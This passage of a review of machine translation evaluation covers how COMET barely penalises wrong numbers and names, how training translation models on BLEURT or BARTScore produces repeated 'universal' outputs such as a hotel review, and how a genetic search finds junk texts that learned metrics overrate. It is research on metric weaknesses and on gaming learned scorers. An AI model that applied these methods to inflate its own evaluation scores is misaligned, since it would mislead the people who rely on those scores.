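These findings seem to conflict with tests that add errors to translations. The WMT 2021 organisers found that COMET mostly scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) later tested the 2021 COMET model on machine translations with a single added error. When the error was critical, such as a wrong number or name, the model scored the intact version higher 96% of the time.

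The two results are compatible if COMET lowers the score for a wrong number, but only slightly. Amrhein and Sennrich measured the size of the drop for the 2020 model. They kept the 100 samples as stand-in references, took the human reference translation h as the candidate, and made a single change to obtain h′. The sensitivity to that change is

Δ = (1/100) · Σ [u(x, h′, s) − u(x, h, s)], summed over the 100 samples s

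where u is the COMET score and x the source. They altered numbers, names and, as a yardstick, random nouns. The table shows the average fall in score, with German–English before the slash and English–German after it.

| Change | Number | Name | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one character | 0.047 / 0.024 | 0.054 / 0.053 | 0.255 / 0.160 |
| Delete one character | 0.048 / 0.037 | 0.044 / 0.044 | 0.214 / 0.113 |
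| Substitute one character | 0.024 / 0.011 | 0.056 / 0.064 | 0.270 / 0.180 |
| Replace the whole item | 0.064 / 0.040 | 0.122 / 0.103 | 0.320 / 0.347 |

On average, altering a noun lowered the COMET score about six times as much as altering a number and more than three times as much as altering a name. The single-character rows exaggerate the difference somewhat, because changing a letter usually turns a noun into a misspelling, whereas changing a digit produces another valid number. When the whole item was replaced, which is a fairer comparison, a wrong noun still lowered the score five to nine times as much as a wrong number. BLEU, by contrast, fell further for numbers and names than for nouns.

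Flawed stand-in references do not explain this result. When the researchers instead altered beam search outputs and compared them with the two human translations, all the score drops grew, but altering nouns still lowered the score about five times as much as altering numbers.

The small size of these drops explains how COMET could prefer "1980". Swapping one error-free human translation for the other moved the COMET score up or down by 0.111 on average, while a wrong number lowered it by at most 0.064 on average. Averaging over 100 stand-in references gives little protection, because the penalty is too small against nearly all of them. Karpinska and colleagues found a similar imbalance across learned metrics. A wrong number lowered the score by between 0.4% and 7% of the drop for an empty translation. Repeating the last word four times, which leaves the meaning clear, lowered it by between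 9% and 72% of that drop.

COMET also receives the source sentence, which contains the correct number, but the source has little influence on its score. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) paired good translations with either a source or a reference from an unrelated example. For German–English, COMET's average fell from 0.890 to 0.846 with the wrong source and to 0.428 with the wrong reference. Since an unrelated source lowers the average by only 0.044, a single number that disagrees with the source is unlikely to lower a translation's score much. Metrics that read the texts jointly may make better use of the source. When *The Inside Story* traced UniTE's scores back to individual words, access to the source clearly helped to locate only one type of critical error, incorrect numbers.

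*Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), on English–Korean translation, offers a different explanation: a name makes up only a small part of a sentence. That may be why a single wrong word lowers the score only slightly, but it can't explain the gap in the table, since a noun is an equally small part.

### Retraining COMET on wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich considered whether such errors might be too rare in COMET's training data, which consists of ordinary system output. To test this, they retrained the 2020 model on about 640,000 original examples and 61,000 synthetic ones. To make the synthetic examples, they took translations between English and German, changed a number or a character in a name, and lowered the human rating by a fixed penalty. They trained three models, with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations.

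The smallest penalty changed little. With the largest, the average drop in score for an altered number rose from 0.037 to 0.393, and for an altered name from 0.068 to 0.343. Both now slightly exceeded the drop for an altered noun, 0.337. Substituting a single digit still lowered the score less than substituting a letter in a noun. Replacing a whole name, which was not among the synthetic errors, lowered the score more than twice as much as before, so the training carried over to some extent. The retrained models also ranked translation systems about as well as the original, with an average change in correlation of at most 0.006.

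The improvement was much smaller when they used the model with the largest penalty for MBR decoding:

| F1 (%) | COMET 2020 | Retrained | chrF++ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, German–English | 90.3 | 92.7 | 91.2 | 93.9 |
| Numbers, English–German | 89.1 | 90.2 | 93.4 | 91.4 |
| Names, German–English | 65.3 | 66.5 | 67.6 | 65.1 |
| Names, English–German | 54.2 | 60.5 | 62.4 | 62.5 |

Amrhein and Sennrich conclude that the retrained model still can't beat the lexical metrics. That is true from English into German, but from German into English it beats one of the two. The gain in sensitivity was largest when about 10% of the data was synthetic and shrank beyond that, as the model saw fewer intact translations to contrast with the damaged ones.

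They suspect that the cause is XLM-RoBERTa, the language model inside COMET. During its original training, it may have learned very similar representations for different numbers and for different rare words, and later training on ratings may not be enough to separate them. They cite evidence that language models of that period were bad at filling in missing numbers, such as how many legs a bird has, but they did not test the explanation directly. The tenfold rise in sensitivity shows that the retrained network can distinguish many altered numbers from correct ones, so the representations can't be identical. Another possibility, which they left for later work, is that human raters had failed to mark down wrong numbers.

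Other attempts at a repair had mixed results. Alves, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Robust MT Evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation*, built a program that generates translations with critical errors. They found that metrics were getting better at detecting such errors but still tended to do poorly on names and numbers. Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, used that program to retrain COMET on translations with wrong numbers and names. Accuracy stayed at 93.7% on the pairs from DEMETR but rose from 59% to 63% on the mistranslations in ACES. Marking whether each piece of a word in the candidate matched the reference raised accuracy to 96.2% on DEMETR but barely raised it on the ACES mistranslations.

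The ACES results for altered details indicate that newer metrics have reduced the problem, but they have not removed it. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, tested COMET-22, xCOMET and MetricX-24 on errors such as translating "duke" as "king". All the metrics missed some kinds of error, though MetricX-24 did best overall. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) compared metrics with human judgements and found good general agreement, but the metrics did not always weight the key words in a sentence as a person would.

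One response is to measure name translation separately. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) describes a competition on translating names that scored systems by the harmonic mean of COMET and the proportion of names translated correctly, so a system had to do well on both. The paper's three approaches had similar COMET scores, but those using Google's Gemini model translated names better.

### What sampling can find

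Sampling finds only errors that the translation model itself makes. A real selection system would encounter these errors, which makes them more useful than artificial damage for anyone who uses a metric to select translations. However, the rates depend on the translation model. Amrhein and Sennrich used a small model and drew samples without excluding improbable tokens, which yields more bad candidates than beam search. A stronger model would produce fewer candidates with wrong numbers, so the 7.2% and 16.6% are not estimates for current systems. The low penalty for a wrong number is a property of COMET and doesn't depend on how often such errors occur.

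The method also relies on people to recognise a pattern before a program can count it. Errors in numbers and names stood out and were easy to count. The researchers found reversed meanings, such as when a negation was lost, and nonsensical German compounds, but did not measure how common they were. They examined only COMET and one language pair.

Nearly all of the 100 samples are attempts to translate the source, so this experiment would almost certainly not reveal whether COMET also gives high scores to a string of unrelated words, or to one stock sentence regardless of the source. Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, call the experiment the closest earlier work to their own, but argue that altering the candidates to raise their scores can uncover unexpected kinds of defects.

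## Translation models trained to maximise a metric, and BLEURT's universal translations (2023)

The sampling that Amrhein and Sennrich used reveals only errors that the translation model already makes. Training the model to raise its metric score can reveal more, because each update changes what the model produces. If the metric overrates some kind of text, the model can gradually learn to produce it, even if it almost never did so at the start. Yan and colleagues tested metrics this way by fine-tuning translation models on one metric at a time and examining the resulting translations.

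### Minimum risk training

A translation model normally learns by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of each successive word of a human translation without using a metric. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) introduced a second training stage for neural models. The model generates several translations of a sentence, a metric scores them against the reference, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

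For a source x with reference y, let S(x) be the set of candidates and P(ŷ|x) the probability that the model assigns to candidate ŷ. The loss Δ(ŷ, y) is the metric's score with a minus sign. The risk is the expected loss:

R = Σ Q(ŷ|x) · Δ(ŷ, y), summed over all training pairs (x, y) and all ŷ in S(x)

Q(ŷ|x) = P(ŷ|x)^α / Σ P(y′|x)^α, where the sum runs over every y′ in S(x)

Q rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 over the candidates, since no program can list every possible translation. The exponent α sets how much more weight Q gives to the most probable candidates. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower R. It needs the metric's scores but not their derivatives, so it works with any metric.

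Differentiating R shows what happens to each candidate. If u is a candidate's score and ū is the average score weighted by Q, a training step pushes the logarithm of the candidate's probability up or down in proportion to

Q(ŷ|x) · (u − ū)

Candidates that score above the average become more probable, and those that score below it become less probable. The table uses the numbers from Shen and colleagues' three-candidate example and adds the push for α = 1.

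| Candidate | Score | Probability before | Push | Probability in a lower-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 × (1.0 − 0.5) = +0.10 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.10 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 | 0.2 |

The expected score rises from 0.50 to 0.83. The reference affects the update only through the score, so the update would be the same if candidate 1 were nonsense to which the metric gave the same score.

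Minimum risk training worked well with BLEU as the metric. Shen and colleagues report a blind comparison of 100 Chinese–English translations in which two evaluators judged its output better in about 54% of cases and worse in about 23%.

### Seven training goals in six language directions

Yan and colleagues, from Nanjing University and ByteDance, published their study in July 2023. They first trained a fairly small model by maximum likelihood for each of six directions, English to and from German, Chinese and Finnish. They then fine-tuned each model separately on BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT-20, an early COMET model trained on MQM scores, and two versions of UniTE, one using only the reference and one also using the source. In each of the 42 runs, they tracked all the other metrics. BERTScore and BARTScore both rely on pretrained language models, and neither was trained on human ratings.

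Beam search generated 12 candidate translations for each source sentence. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) had used this method with BLEU. The group kept the version of the model from each run that scored highest on the optimised metric. The table gives the percentage change in each English–German score relative to the model before fine-tuning.

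| Optimised metric | Its own score | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE (source and reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 | +4.0 |
| BARTScore | +92.2 | −100.0 | −176.8 | −79.8 | −574.4 | −385.8 |
| BLEURT | +15.0 | −100.0 | −107.5 | +15.0 | −435.0 | −408.7 |
| COMET | +13.4 | −14.8 | −3.0 | +1.7 | +13.4 | +9.9 |
| UniTE (reference) | +19.1 | −31.7 | −11.5 | −0.4 | +2.7 | +18.1 |
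| UniTE (source and reference) | +21.7 | −39.1 | −15.3 | −2.4 | −4.3 | +21.7 |

A fall of more than 100% means a positive score turned negative. These percentages aren't comparable between metrics, because the same drop is a larger percentage when the starting score is close to zero. Optimising BLEU changed nothing here, probably because the group had already used BLEU to choose the starting model.

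The large differences between the English–German rows must come mainly from the metrics, because all the runs started from the same model and used the same procedure. Earlier research had given reason to doubt that the metric causes the changes seen after such training. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues proved that one of the most common reinforcement learning methods for translation does not optimise the expected reward. They suggested that some of the observed gains come from changes in the shape of the probability distribution, whatever the reward. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) credits them with the related point that minimum risk training relies on biased estimates.

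### A hotel review for every source sentence

When the English–German model reached its highest BLEURT score, Yan and colleagues had it translate the 3,003 sentences of the WMT 2014 news test set. It produced one German text 689 times and another 386 times, together 36% of the output. The two texts differ only in one capital letter. Both praise a hotel's location and helpful staff twice, in slightly different words, and both contain "hilfehilfsbereit", a garbled form of the German word for "helpful".

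The group then scored the more frequent version against unrelated references. BLEURT-20 gave it 0.869 against the reference "123", 0.897 against "a" and 0.834 against "May the sunshine always be with you." According to Google Research, which maintains BLEURT, a score of 0 indicates a random output and 1 a perfect one. Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because it scores highly whatever the reference.

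The training run is better evidence that the outputs are "universal" translations than three references, none of them in German. The model's average BLEURT score against real German references rose by 15% while it was producing these texts. Nobody needs to check them against the source to see that they are wrong, because the same hotel review can't be a correct translation of a thousand different news sentences.

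The group also measured how repetitive the output was, using the entropy of the sentence frequencies:

H = −Σ p(s) · log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the share of the output that consists of sentence s. The human references have an entropy of 11.55. This is also log₂ 3,003, the highest possible value, which a test set reaches when no sentence occurs twice. The output of the BLEURT-trained model had an entropy of 6.58, the value for about 96 different sentences in equal numbers.

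A universal translation scores highly for every source, whereas a correct translation does so for only one, so updates from unrelated training sentences can all push the model towards the universal translation. This may explain how a single text could come to make up so much of the output once it had appeared among the 12 candidates for some sentences.

The collapse did not happen in every translation direction. The table gives the percentage changes when Yan and colleagues trained models to maximise BLEURT, and the training step at which the BLEURT score peaked.

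| Direction | Steps | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | UniTE (source and reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 5,750 | +15.0 | −100.0 | −435.0 | −408.7 |
| English–Chinese | 3,500 | +29.0 | −96.8 | −349.4 | −472.0 |
| English–Finnish | 1,400 | +2.2 | −51.2 | −8.0 | −9.9 |
| German–English | 100 | +0.4 | −1.3 | +2.6 | +3.2 |
| Chinese–English | 550 | +1.7 | −7.1 | +12.0 | +20.3 |
| Finnish–English | 250 | +0.3 | −3.7 | +1.0 | +1.3 |

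In training runs for translation into English, BLEURT rose for at most a few hundred steps, and COMET and UniTE rose with it. The translation models stayed close to their starting points. The runs therefore found no universal English translation, but one could still exist.

An earlier study, also of translation into English, had reached an encouraging conclusion. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) tested whether training models on the original English-only BLEURT would improve their translations or produce meaningless text that BLEURT scored highly. For each sentence, the training widened the gap in probability between the best and worst of ten candidate translations. BLEURT scores rose by 11% to 80% in four language pairs, but BLEU fell in three of them, most sharply for Japanese–English, from 28.8 to 20.8.

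Shu and colleagues examined 40 translations on which BLEURT had risen and BLEU had fallen, and judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. Crowd workers also compared the BLEURT-trained models with the originals on about 150 sentences. The new translations covered more of the content in 23% of cases and less in 17%. That difference is only about nine sentences, though Shu and colleagues see it as a clear improvement in coverage. Their results show that a model's BLEURT score can rise a lot while its BLEU score falls a lot, without the model collapsing.

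Yan and colleagues don't explain why the translation direction mattered so much. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is the balance of languages in BLEURT's training data. *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021), the study behind BLEURT-20, used 479,000 rated translations in 12 languages and describes the set as heavily skewed towards English. With fewer ratings in German or Chinese, the network's scores for unusual text in those languages would depend more on chance.

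BLEURT-20 dates from 2021, but newer metrics can still mislead a model in training. *Mending the Holes* (2026) shows failures of MetricX that lead to reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### When COMET, UniTE or BARTScore is the goal

Optimising COMET had much milder effects. In all six translation directions, both versions of UniTE rose along with COMET, while BLEU fell by 3% to 15%. Optimising UniTE lowered BLEU more, by 6% to 39%, and raised COMET in most runs. Yan and colleagues conclude that COMET and UniTE may be the more robust metrics. They note that their method can't detect a flaw that all the metrics share, and they had no human ratings. For English–German, optimising the version of UniTE that uses both source and reference lowered BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET as well as BLEU. The translations may have become worse in a way that UniTE misses, or they may just have moved away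 from the wording of the references.

BARTScore was a worse training objective than BLEURT. Optimising it reduced BLEU by at least 98% in five of the six translation directions. For the Finnish–English model, BLEU fell by only 8%, and BARTScore rose by just 1%. The German–English model's two most frequent outputs consisted of the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times. They appeared 141 and 137 times, together making up about 9% of the test set.

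### What was shown about the causes

A universal translation arises only if the translation model produces it and the metric overrates it. Yan and colleagues have direct though incomplete evidence for the first condition. They searched the English–German model's parallel training texts and found many hotel reviews with nearly the same content, such as clean rooms and friendly staff, but they don't report how many.

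Research on hallucinations, translations with little or no connection to the source, makes the link plausible. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) added mismatched sentence pairs to the training data of small German–English models to test whether particular kinds of noise cause particular hallucinations. Yan and colleagues cite it as showing that they do. Models trained without any metric can also produce hotel reviews. In an example from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022), a model translated a German invitation to move into the room, open the windows and enjoy the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

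But frequent hotel reviews can't be the whole explanation. The German–English model learned from the same parallel texts and did not collapse when trained to maximise BLEURT. The English–Chinese model collapsed even though it had learned from a different collection, in which nobody has reported a surplus of hotel reviews. To show that the reviews caused the German text, someone would have to remove them, retrain the model and repeat the BLEURT training.

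Why BLEURT overrates the text is less clear. Yan and colleagues suggest that its artificial training data are partly responsible. They say BLEURT's data come from the same corpora as the translation model's, and that generating more examples from them may amplify the noise. BLEURT's training doesn't support this explanation very well. Sellam and colleagues made the artificial pairs for the original BLEURT from Wikipedia, but Yan and colleagues used BLEURT-20. According to Google's documentation page *BLEURT Checkpoints*, that version was trained on about 430,000 rated pairs from the WMT metrics competitions and 160,000 artificial pairs also derived from WMT data. Some of the artificial pairs were perfect, with the reference copied as the candidate, and the others were "catastrophic", with randomly drawn tokens as the candidate. Neither kind obviously explains why BLEURT-20 would score hotel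 reviews highly.

A gap in these data may be a better explanation. Random tokens teach the network to give a jumble of words a low score, but not how to score a mostly grammatical text about the wrong subject. Google later added examples of such text to MetricX's training data. Google Research also concedes that BLEURT doesn't cleanly separate accuracy from fluency, partly because the human ratings mix the two. That would favour any well-formed sentence, but it doesn't explain why this one scored almost 0.9 against "a". The garbled word and the repeated praise suggest that training had moved the translation model beyond ordinary reviews towards wording that BLEURT overrates. Yan and colleagues don't report BLEURT's scores for ordinary hotel reviews from the corpus, which would have been a simple way to check this.

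For BARTScore, the explanation follows more directly from its design. *BARTScore* (2021) measures quality by the probability with which a language model called BART would generate one text from another. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) gives the basic version as

BARTScore = (1/N) · Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, r), summed over the N tokens of the candidate

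where yₜ is the candidate's t-th token and r is the reference. Repetition can raise this average because each further copy of a word is easier to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first "Mallorca!" counts as one token with a log-probability of −12 and every repeat has −0.3. Three copies average −4.2, but sixteen average about −1.0.

Yan and colleagues propose this tendency to reward easily generated text as the cause, but they didn't test it separately, and it doesn't explain everything they found. In another experiment, they reversed the calculation and rewarded the probability of the reference given the candidate. This produced a universal suffix, a string that could follow a correct translation without lowering its score. BART doesn't have to generate the candidate in this setup, so ease of generation can't explain the suffix. More likely, BART can predict the reference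 from the correct part, and the rest has little effect on the prediction.

### Adding the ordinary training loss, or a second metric

Yan and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the collapse of the English–German model under BLEURT. The first was to keep some maximum likelihood training in the mixture:

L = λ · R + (1 − λ) · L_ML

L_ML is the usual loss, which grows when the model assigns a low probability to the words of the human translation. A model that produces the same hotel review for every source would have a very high L_ML. The best results came with λ at 0.4 or 0.6, where scores on the learned metrics rose while BLEU and BERTScore stayed about level. Edunov and colleagues had earlier combined the two losses when training on BLEU.

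Another option is to stop training before the collapse. Up to that point, training on BLEURT alone had raised BLEURT, COMET and UniTE by more than the mixture did, though with some loss in BLEU and BERTScore. Stopping in time requires a second metric to detect when the collapse begins, because BLEURT keeps rising.

The other fix was to train on two metrics at once, so that a translation had to score well on both. Training on BLEURT and BERTScore largely preserved the BLEU score and raised COMET and UniTE considerably. Training on BLEURT and COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5% each, slightly more than training on COMET alone. With either pair, the entropy of the output returned to 11.55, which means no sentence occurred twice.

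These are good results for such simple changes, but the group tested them only for English–German and only with automatic metrics. COMET was part of the reward in the second pair, so its rise there is not independent evidence. The entropy shows that the repeated hotel reviews disappeared, but it would not reveal a flaw that takes a different form in every sentence. Neither repair changes BLEURT, which would still give the hotel review 0.87 if another program produced it.

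### Metrics that rise and fall together

Across the runs into English, two pairs of metrics correlated more closely than the others: BERTScore with BLEURT, and COMET with UniTE. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the language model inside each metric, which they list as BERT for the first pair and XLM-RoBERTa for the second. They conclude that metrics with the same pretrained model score translations by similar criteria. Across the runs out of English, BERTScore and BLEURT still had a correlation of 0.82, despite BLEURT's collapse.

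The explanation fits COMET and UniTE, although both also learned from human ratings. It fits BLEURT and BERTScore less well. BLEURT-20 is built on RemBERT, a separate network from BERT, though Pu and colleagues describe it as a multilingual extension of BERT trained on text in 104 languages. For BERTScore, Yan and colleagues list RoBERTa as well as BERT. Their comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the pretrained model, which would require training otherwise identical metrics from different pretrained models.

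Two metrics can correlate closely without sharing every flaw. BERTScore turned negative while the English–German model was filling its output with hotel reviews, which was enough to expose the problem.

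## Genetic search for high-scoring translations, and how often a held-out metric disagrees (2023)

Yan and colleagues trained translation models until they produced text that a metric overrated. In the same year, Jon and Bojar, of Charles University in Prague, edited a translation model's output without changing the model. Their program changes words at random and keeps the changes that raise a metric's score. It can find texts that no translation model would produce, and it doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which errors the metric misses. Yan and colleagues had compared only averages, but Jon and Bojar also counted how often the optimised metric's score for a sentence rose while a held-out metric's score fell.

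### How the search works

A genetic algorithm is a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It keeps a large population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones more often, recombines and randomly alters the copies, and repeats. Here the candidates are English translations of one Czech sentence. A metric's score serves as their fitness, the number that determines which of them get copied.

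The search starts with 40 translations from a Czech–English model that Jon and Bojar trained, 20 from beam search and 20 from random sampling. The program makes 50 copies of each, for a population of 2,000. It stores every translation as a row of slots, with an empty slot after each word and extra ones at the end so that all rows have the same length. Filling an empty slot inserts a word, and emptying a full one deletes a word. Empty slots do not affect the score.

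Each generation begins with selection. For every translation in the population, the program draws two others at random and copies whichever of the three scores highest. The top-scoring translation is in about three of these groups per generation, so it ends up with about three copies. The program then goes through the copies in pairs. For each pair, with a probability of 0.1, it performs a crossover, in which it cuts both rows after the same randomly chosen slot and swaps everything after the cut.

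The last step, mutation, replaces each word in a row of l slots with a random word from a fixed list with probability 1/l. Insertions and deletions are ten times less likely per slot. At most half the slots hold words, so more than half of the translations stay unchanged, and the search rarely loses a good translation right after finding it.

The Czech sentence "Modelka byla zabita šéfkuchařem" means that a chef killed a fashion model. One of the 40 initial translations was "Model was killed by chef." In the table, the second parent and the edits are invented, and a dot marks an empty slot.

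| Step | Row of slots |
|---|---|
| Parent 1 | Model · was · killed · by · chef · . · · · |
| Parent 2 | She · was · murdered · by · a · cook · . · |
| Child 1 (cut after slot 4) | Model · was · murdered · by · a · cook · . · |
| Child 2 (cut after slot 4) | She · was · killed · by · chef · . · · · |
| Child 1 after a replacement | Model · was · murdered · by · a · stalkier · . · |

The crossover produces two acceptable sentences because the parents' word order happens to match. When the word order differs, crossover mostly produces nonsense, as do most mutations. The metric's score alone determines whether a nonsensical candidate survives.

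After 300 generations, the program has scored up to 600,000 translations of one sentence, many of them duplicates, and it outputs the highest-scoring one. With the slowest combination of metrics, 150 sentences took five days on one graphics card, or about 48 minutes each. Jon and Bojar concede that the method takes a lot of computation and that a more principled search might be possible.

Earlier genetic attacks on language models had a different aim. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a search that changes as few words as possible and tries to preserve the meaning, so that a change in the model's output must be a mistake. Jon and Bojar impose neither restriction. They want texts that are no longer correct translations, so they need another way to show that a text is bad.

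### Counting the disagreements

They use a held-out metric for this. Let O be the score on the optimised metric and H the score on the held-out one. For each source sentence, "init" denotes the initial candidate with the highest O, and "GA" the translation that the genetic algorithm outputs. The sentence yields an adversarial example if

O(init) + m_O < O(GA) and H(init) > H(GA) + m_H

where both margins, m_O and m_H, are 0.001. The first condition requires the optimised score to rise by more than the margin, and the second requires the held-out score to fall by more than the margin.

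The held-out metric was UniTE. Jon and Bojar considered it the most trustworthy metric available because it was the newest, agreed well with human ratings and came from a different team than COMET. They optimised translations for three metrics in separate runs: the 2020 COMET model that Amrhein and Sennrich had also tested, a reference-free COMET-QE model, and BLEU. They gave COMET and BLEU the human reference because the purpose was to find flaws in the metrics, not to translate. They took replacement words from a full English wordlist.

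With COMET-QE as the optimised metric, the sentence about the chef turned out like this:

| Translation | COMET-QE (optimised) | UniTE (held-out) |
|---|---|---|
| Model was killed by chef. | 0.2804 | 0.6965 |
| Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier | 0.6389 | −1.2247 |
| Change | +0.3585 | −1.9212 |

The new text contains the names of a people in Nepal and a town in Missouri, and two adjectives replace the mention of the chef. Both changes are several hundred times larger than the margin, and even a reader who knows no Czech can see that UniTE is right.

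Jon and Bojar ran the test on the first 150 sentences of the WMT 2018 Czech–English news test set. The last column of the table is recalculated from their counts as a share of the sentences for which the search raised the optimised score.

| Optimised metric | Its score rose | UniTE also fell | Share of all 150 | Share of those that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 128 | 57 | 38% | 45% |
| COMET-QE | 148 | 142 | 95% | 96% |
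| BLEU | 150 | 113 | 75% | 75% |

If increases in the optimised metric were unrelated to changes in UniTE, UniTE would fall about half the time. With 128 sentences, the 45% rate for COMET can't be distinguished from half. Judged by UniTE, then, raising the COMET score brought roughly no benefit but did no systematic harm. Raising the COMET-QE score, however, almost always came with a lower UniTE score.

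The gap between the two COMET models is much too large to be due to chance. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 31% to 46% for COMET and 90% to 97% for COMET-QE. Jon and Bojar note that the two kinds of metric had correlated about equally well with human ratings of well-formed translations, so the usual validation would not have revealed the difference.

The comparison favours COMET in one respect, because it scored texts against the human reference and a text loses points as it drifts from that reference. COMET-QE had only the source, so no correct English text constrained the search. The comparison fairly tests each metric with its intended inputs, but the 38% doesn't show how COMET would behave in MBR decoding, where it has no human reference.

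BLEU's 75% disagreement rate partly reflects how far the search got in 300 generations with a very long list of mostly irrelevant words. The reference itself has the highest possible BLEU score, so a search that ran to completion would end with a perfect translation and no disagreement. This search stopped well short of that, with an average BLEU of 54.

The three rates do not measure how bad the translations are. A margin of 0.001 is tiny on UniTE's scale (the chef sentence fell by almost 2), so a harmless change of wording can count as a disagreement. Jon and Bojar do not report how much the counts would shrink with a wider margin. In the ten examples they print for COMET, UniTE fell by between 0.06 and 0.70, but they chose those examples because they were interesting. No one checked all the translations by hand; Jon and Bojar did that only for a later dataset. Huang and Baldwin found that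 learned metrics tend to lower the scores of damaged sentences too much. UniTE may do so as well, so the direction of a large fall is more reliable than its size.

If UniTE shares weaknesses with COMET, 38% is an underestimate. Jon and Bojar concede that some overlap is likely, and later work on selecting translations supports this. The problem is less serious for COMET-QE, because UniTE disagreed with it on nearly every sentence.

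The sample is also narrower than its size suggests, because the first 150 sentences of a test set come from a few complete news articles. Many of the published examples come from three stories, about a shop, a travel warning for Missouri and the murder of a model. One sentence, "Řekl, že cítil adrenalin" ("He said he felt adrenaline"), appears twice with identical results. Jon and Bojar themselves call for larger experiments.

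### What the averages hide

Mean UniTE rose from 0.300 for the translation model's ordinary output, the most probable of its candidates, to 0.474 after the search had optimised COMET with the full wordlist. UniTE still fell on 57 of the 150 sentences, so the means alone give too favourable a picture of how optimising COMET affected the translations.

The two results use different baselines, though. The 57 sentences are those on which UniTE fell relative to the initial candidate with the highest COMET score, and those candidates already had a mean UniTE score of 0.477. The whole gain came from using the reference to choose among the 40 candidates. The 300 generations of editing then barely changed the average, because large losses on some sentences cancelled out gains on others.

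The choice of replacement words greatly affected these averages. In other runs, Jon and Bojar allowed only words that already occurred in the 40 candidates, or added dictionary translations of each Czech word. The table gives mean UniTE before and after the search. Some figures average several runs, while those for the full wordlist come from one run each.

| Optimised metric | Best initial candidate | Words from the candidates | Candidates and dictionary | Full wordlist |
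|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.477 | 0.582 | 0.588 | 0.474 |
| BLEU | 0.324 | 0.064 | 0.063 | −0.249 |
| chrF | 0.382 | −0.062 | −0.078 | −0.510 |
| COMET-QE | 0.327 | – | 0.032 | −0.326 |

When the search used relevant words, optimising COMET against a known reference raised UniTE scores well above those from choosing among the candidates, and BLEURT and BLEU scores rose too. The disagreement on 38% of sentences therefore came from searching through words like "molluscan", which a translation model would hardly ever propose for a news story. Jon and Bojar did not count disagreements for the narrower word lists, but the average scores suggest that the rate for COMET would be lower.

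Translations optimised for COMET-QE score badly on UniTE even when they use ordinary words. They average 0.032 when the search is limited to the candidates and the dictionary, so rare words explain no more than about half of the drop in score.

The lexical metrics did worst in this test with a known reference. With the dictionary, the search raised the average chrF score from 65.4 to 87.1 while mean UniTE dropped below zero. BLEU had passed He and colleagues' translation tests, but those only checked whether the score falls when a good translation gets worse. The genetic search tests whether a text can score higher while getting worse, which can happen in many ways when a metric only counts matches.

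### What the winning texts look like

COMET-QE gave higher scores to translations with added words, especially adjectives, adverbs and names that have no counterpart in the source. It also scored very unusual words highly and gave little weight to punctuation, which was missing from most of the published translations by the end of the search. "He said he felt an adrenaline rush" became "Manilius nunks demised he felt adrenaline", and its COMET-QE score rose from 0.611 to 0.850.

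Jon and Bojar suspect that COMET-QE is biased either towards longer texts or towards specific statements, whatever the source contains. Length in words can't be the whole explanation, because the sentence about adrenaline shrank from seven words to six, and "It is intimate" shrank from three to two when it became "Npaktos intimate". But language models split rare words into more pieces, so the metric's input may still have grown longer. A full wordlist also consists mostly of rare words, so the search had few common ones to try, and the results can't show that COMET-QE scores rare words above equally wrong common ones.

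The texts that scored highest under COMET were usually closer to the source. In one, the police take a man into custody "without accubation of a crime", where the initial translation had "accusation". Accubation is the practice of reclining at meals. COMET's score rose by 0.02, while UniTE's fell by 0.07. Another text describes a cycling trip through Moravia, the eastern part of the Czech Republic. The initial translation wrongly had "Moray", which the search changed to "Christiania". COMET's score rose from 0.831 to 0.946, although neither place is in the Czech Republic. This fits Amrhein and Sennrich's finding that the same model barely penalises wrong names.

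COMET could also give badly wrong scores when the initial candidate was poor. For a Czech idiom about carrying on as if nothing had happened, the best of the 40 candidates, "It was as if he wasn't snubbing", scored −0.242, while "As if it didn't affaite mommet" scored 0.686.

Under BLEU, the winning texts kept the phrases that matched the reference and filled the rest with junk, often at the end of the sentence. One translation stops correctly after "issued for the US" and then continues with "Hopedale Semitize". Jon and Bojar don't explain this pattern, but it follows from BLEU's formula. BLEU multiplies the share of matching word sequences by a penalty for candidates that are shorter than the reference. For a candidate of c words and a longer reference of r words, the penalty factor is exp(1 − r/c). Appending one junk word softens the penalty and dilutes the matches, and the two effects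 on the logarithm of BLEU add up to roughly

r/c² − 1/c = (r − c)/c²

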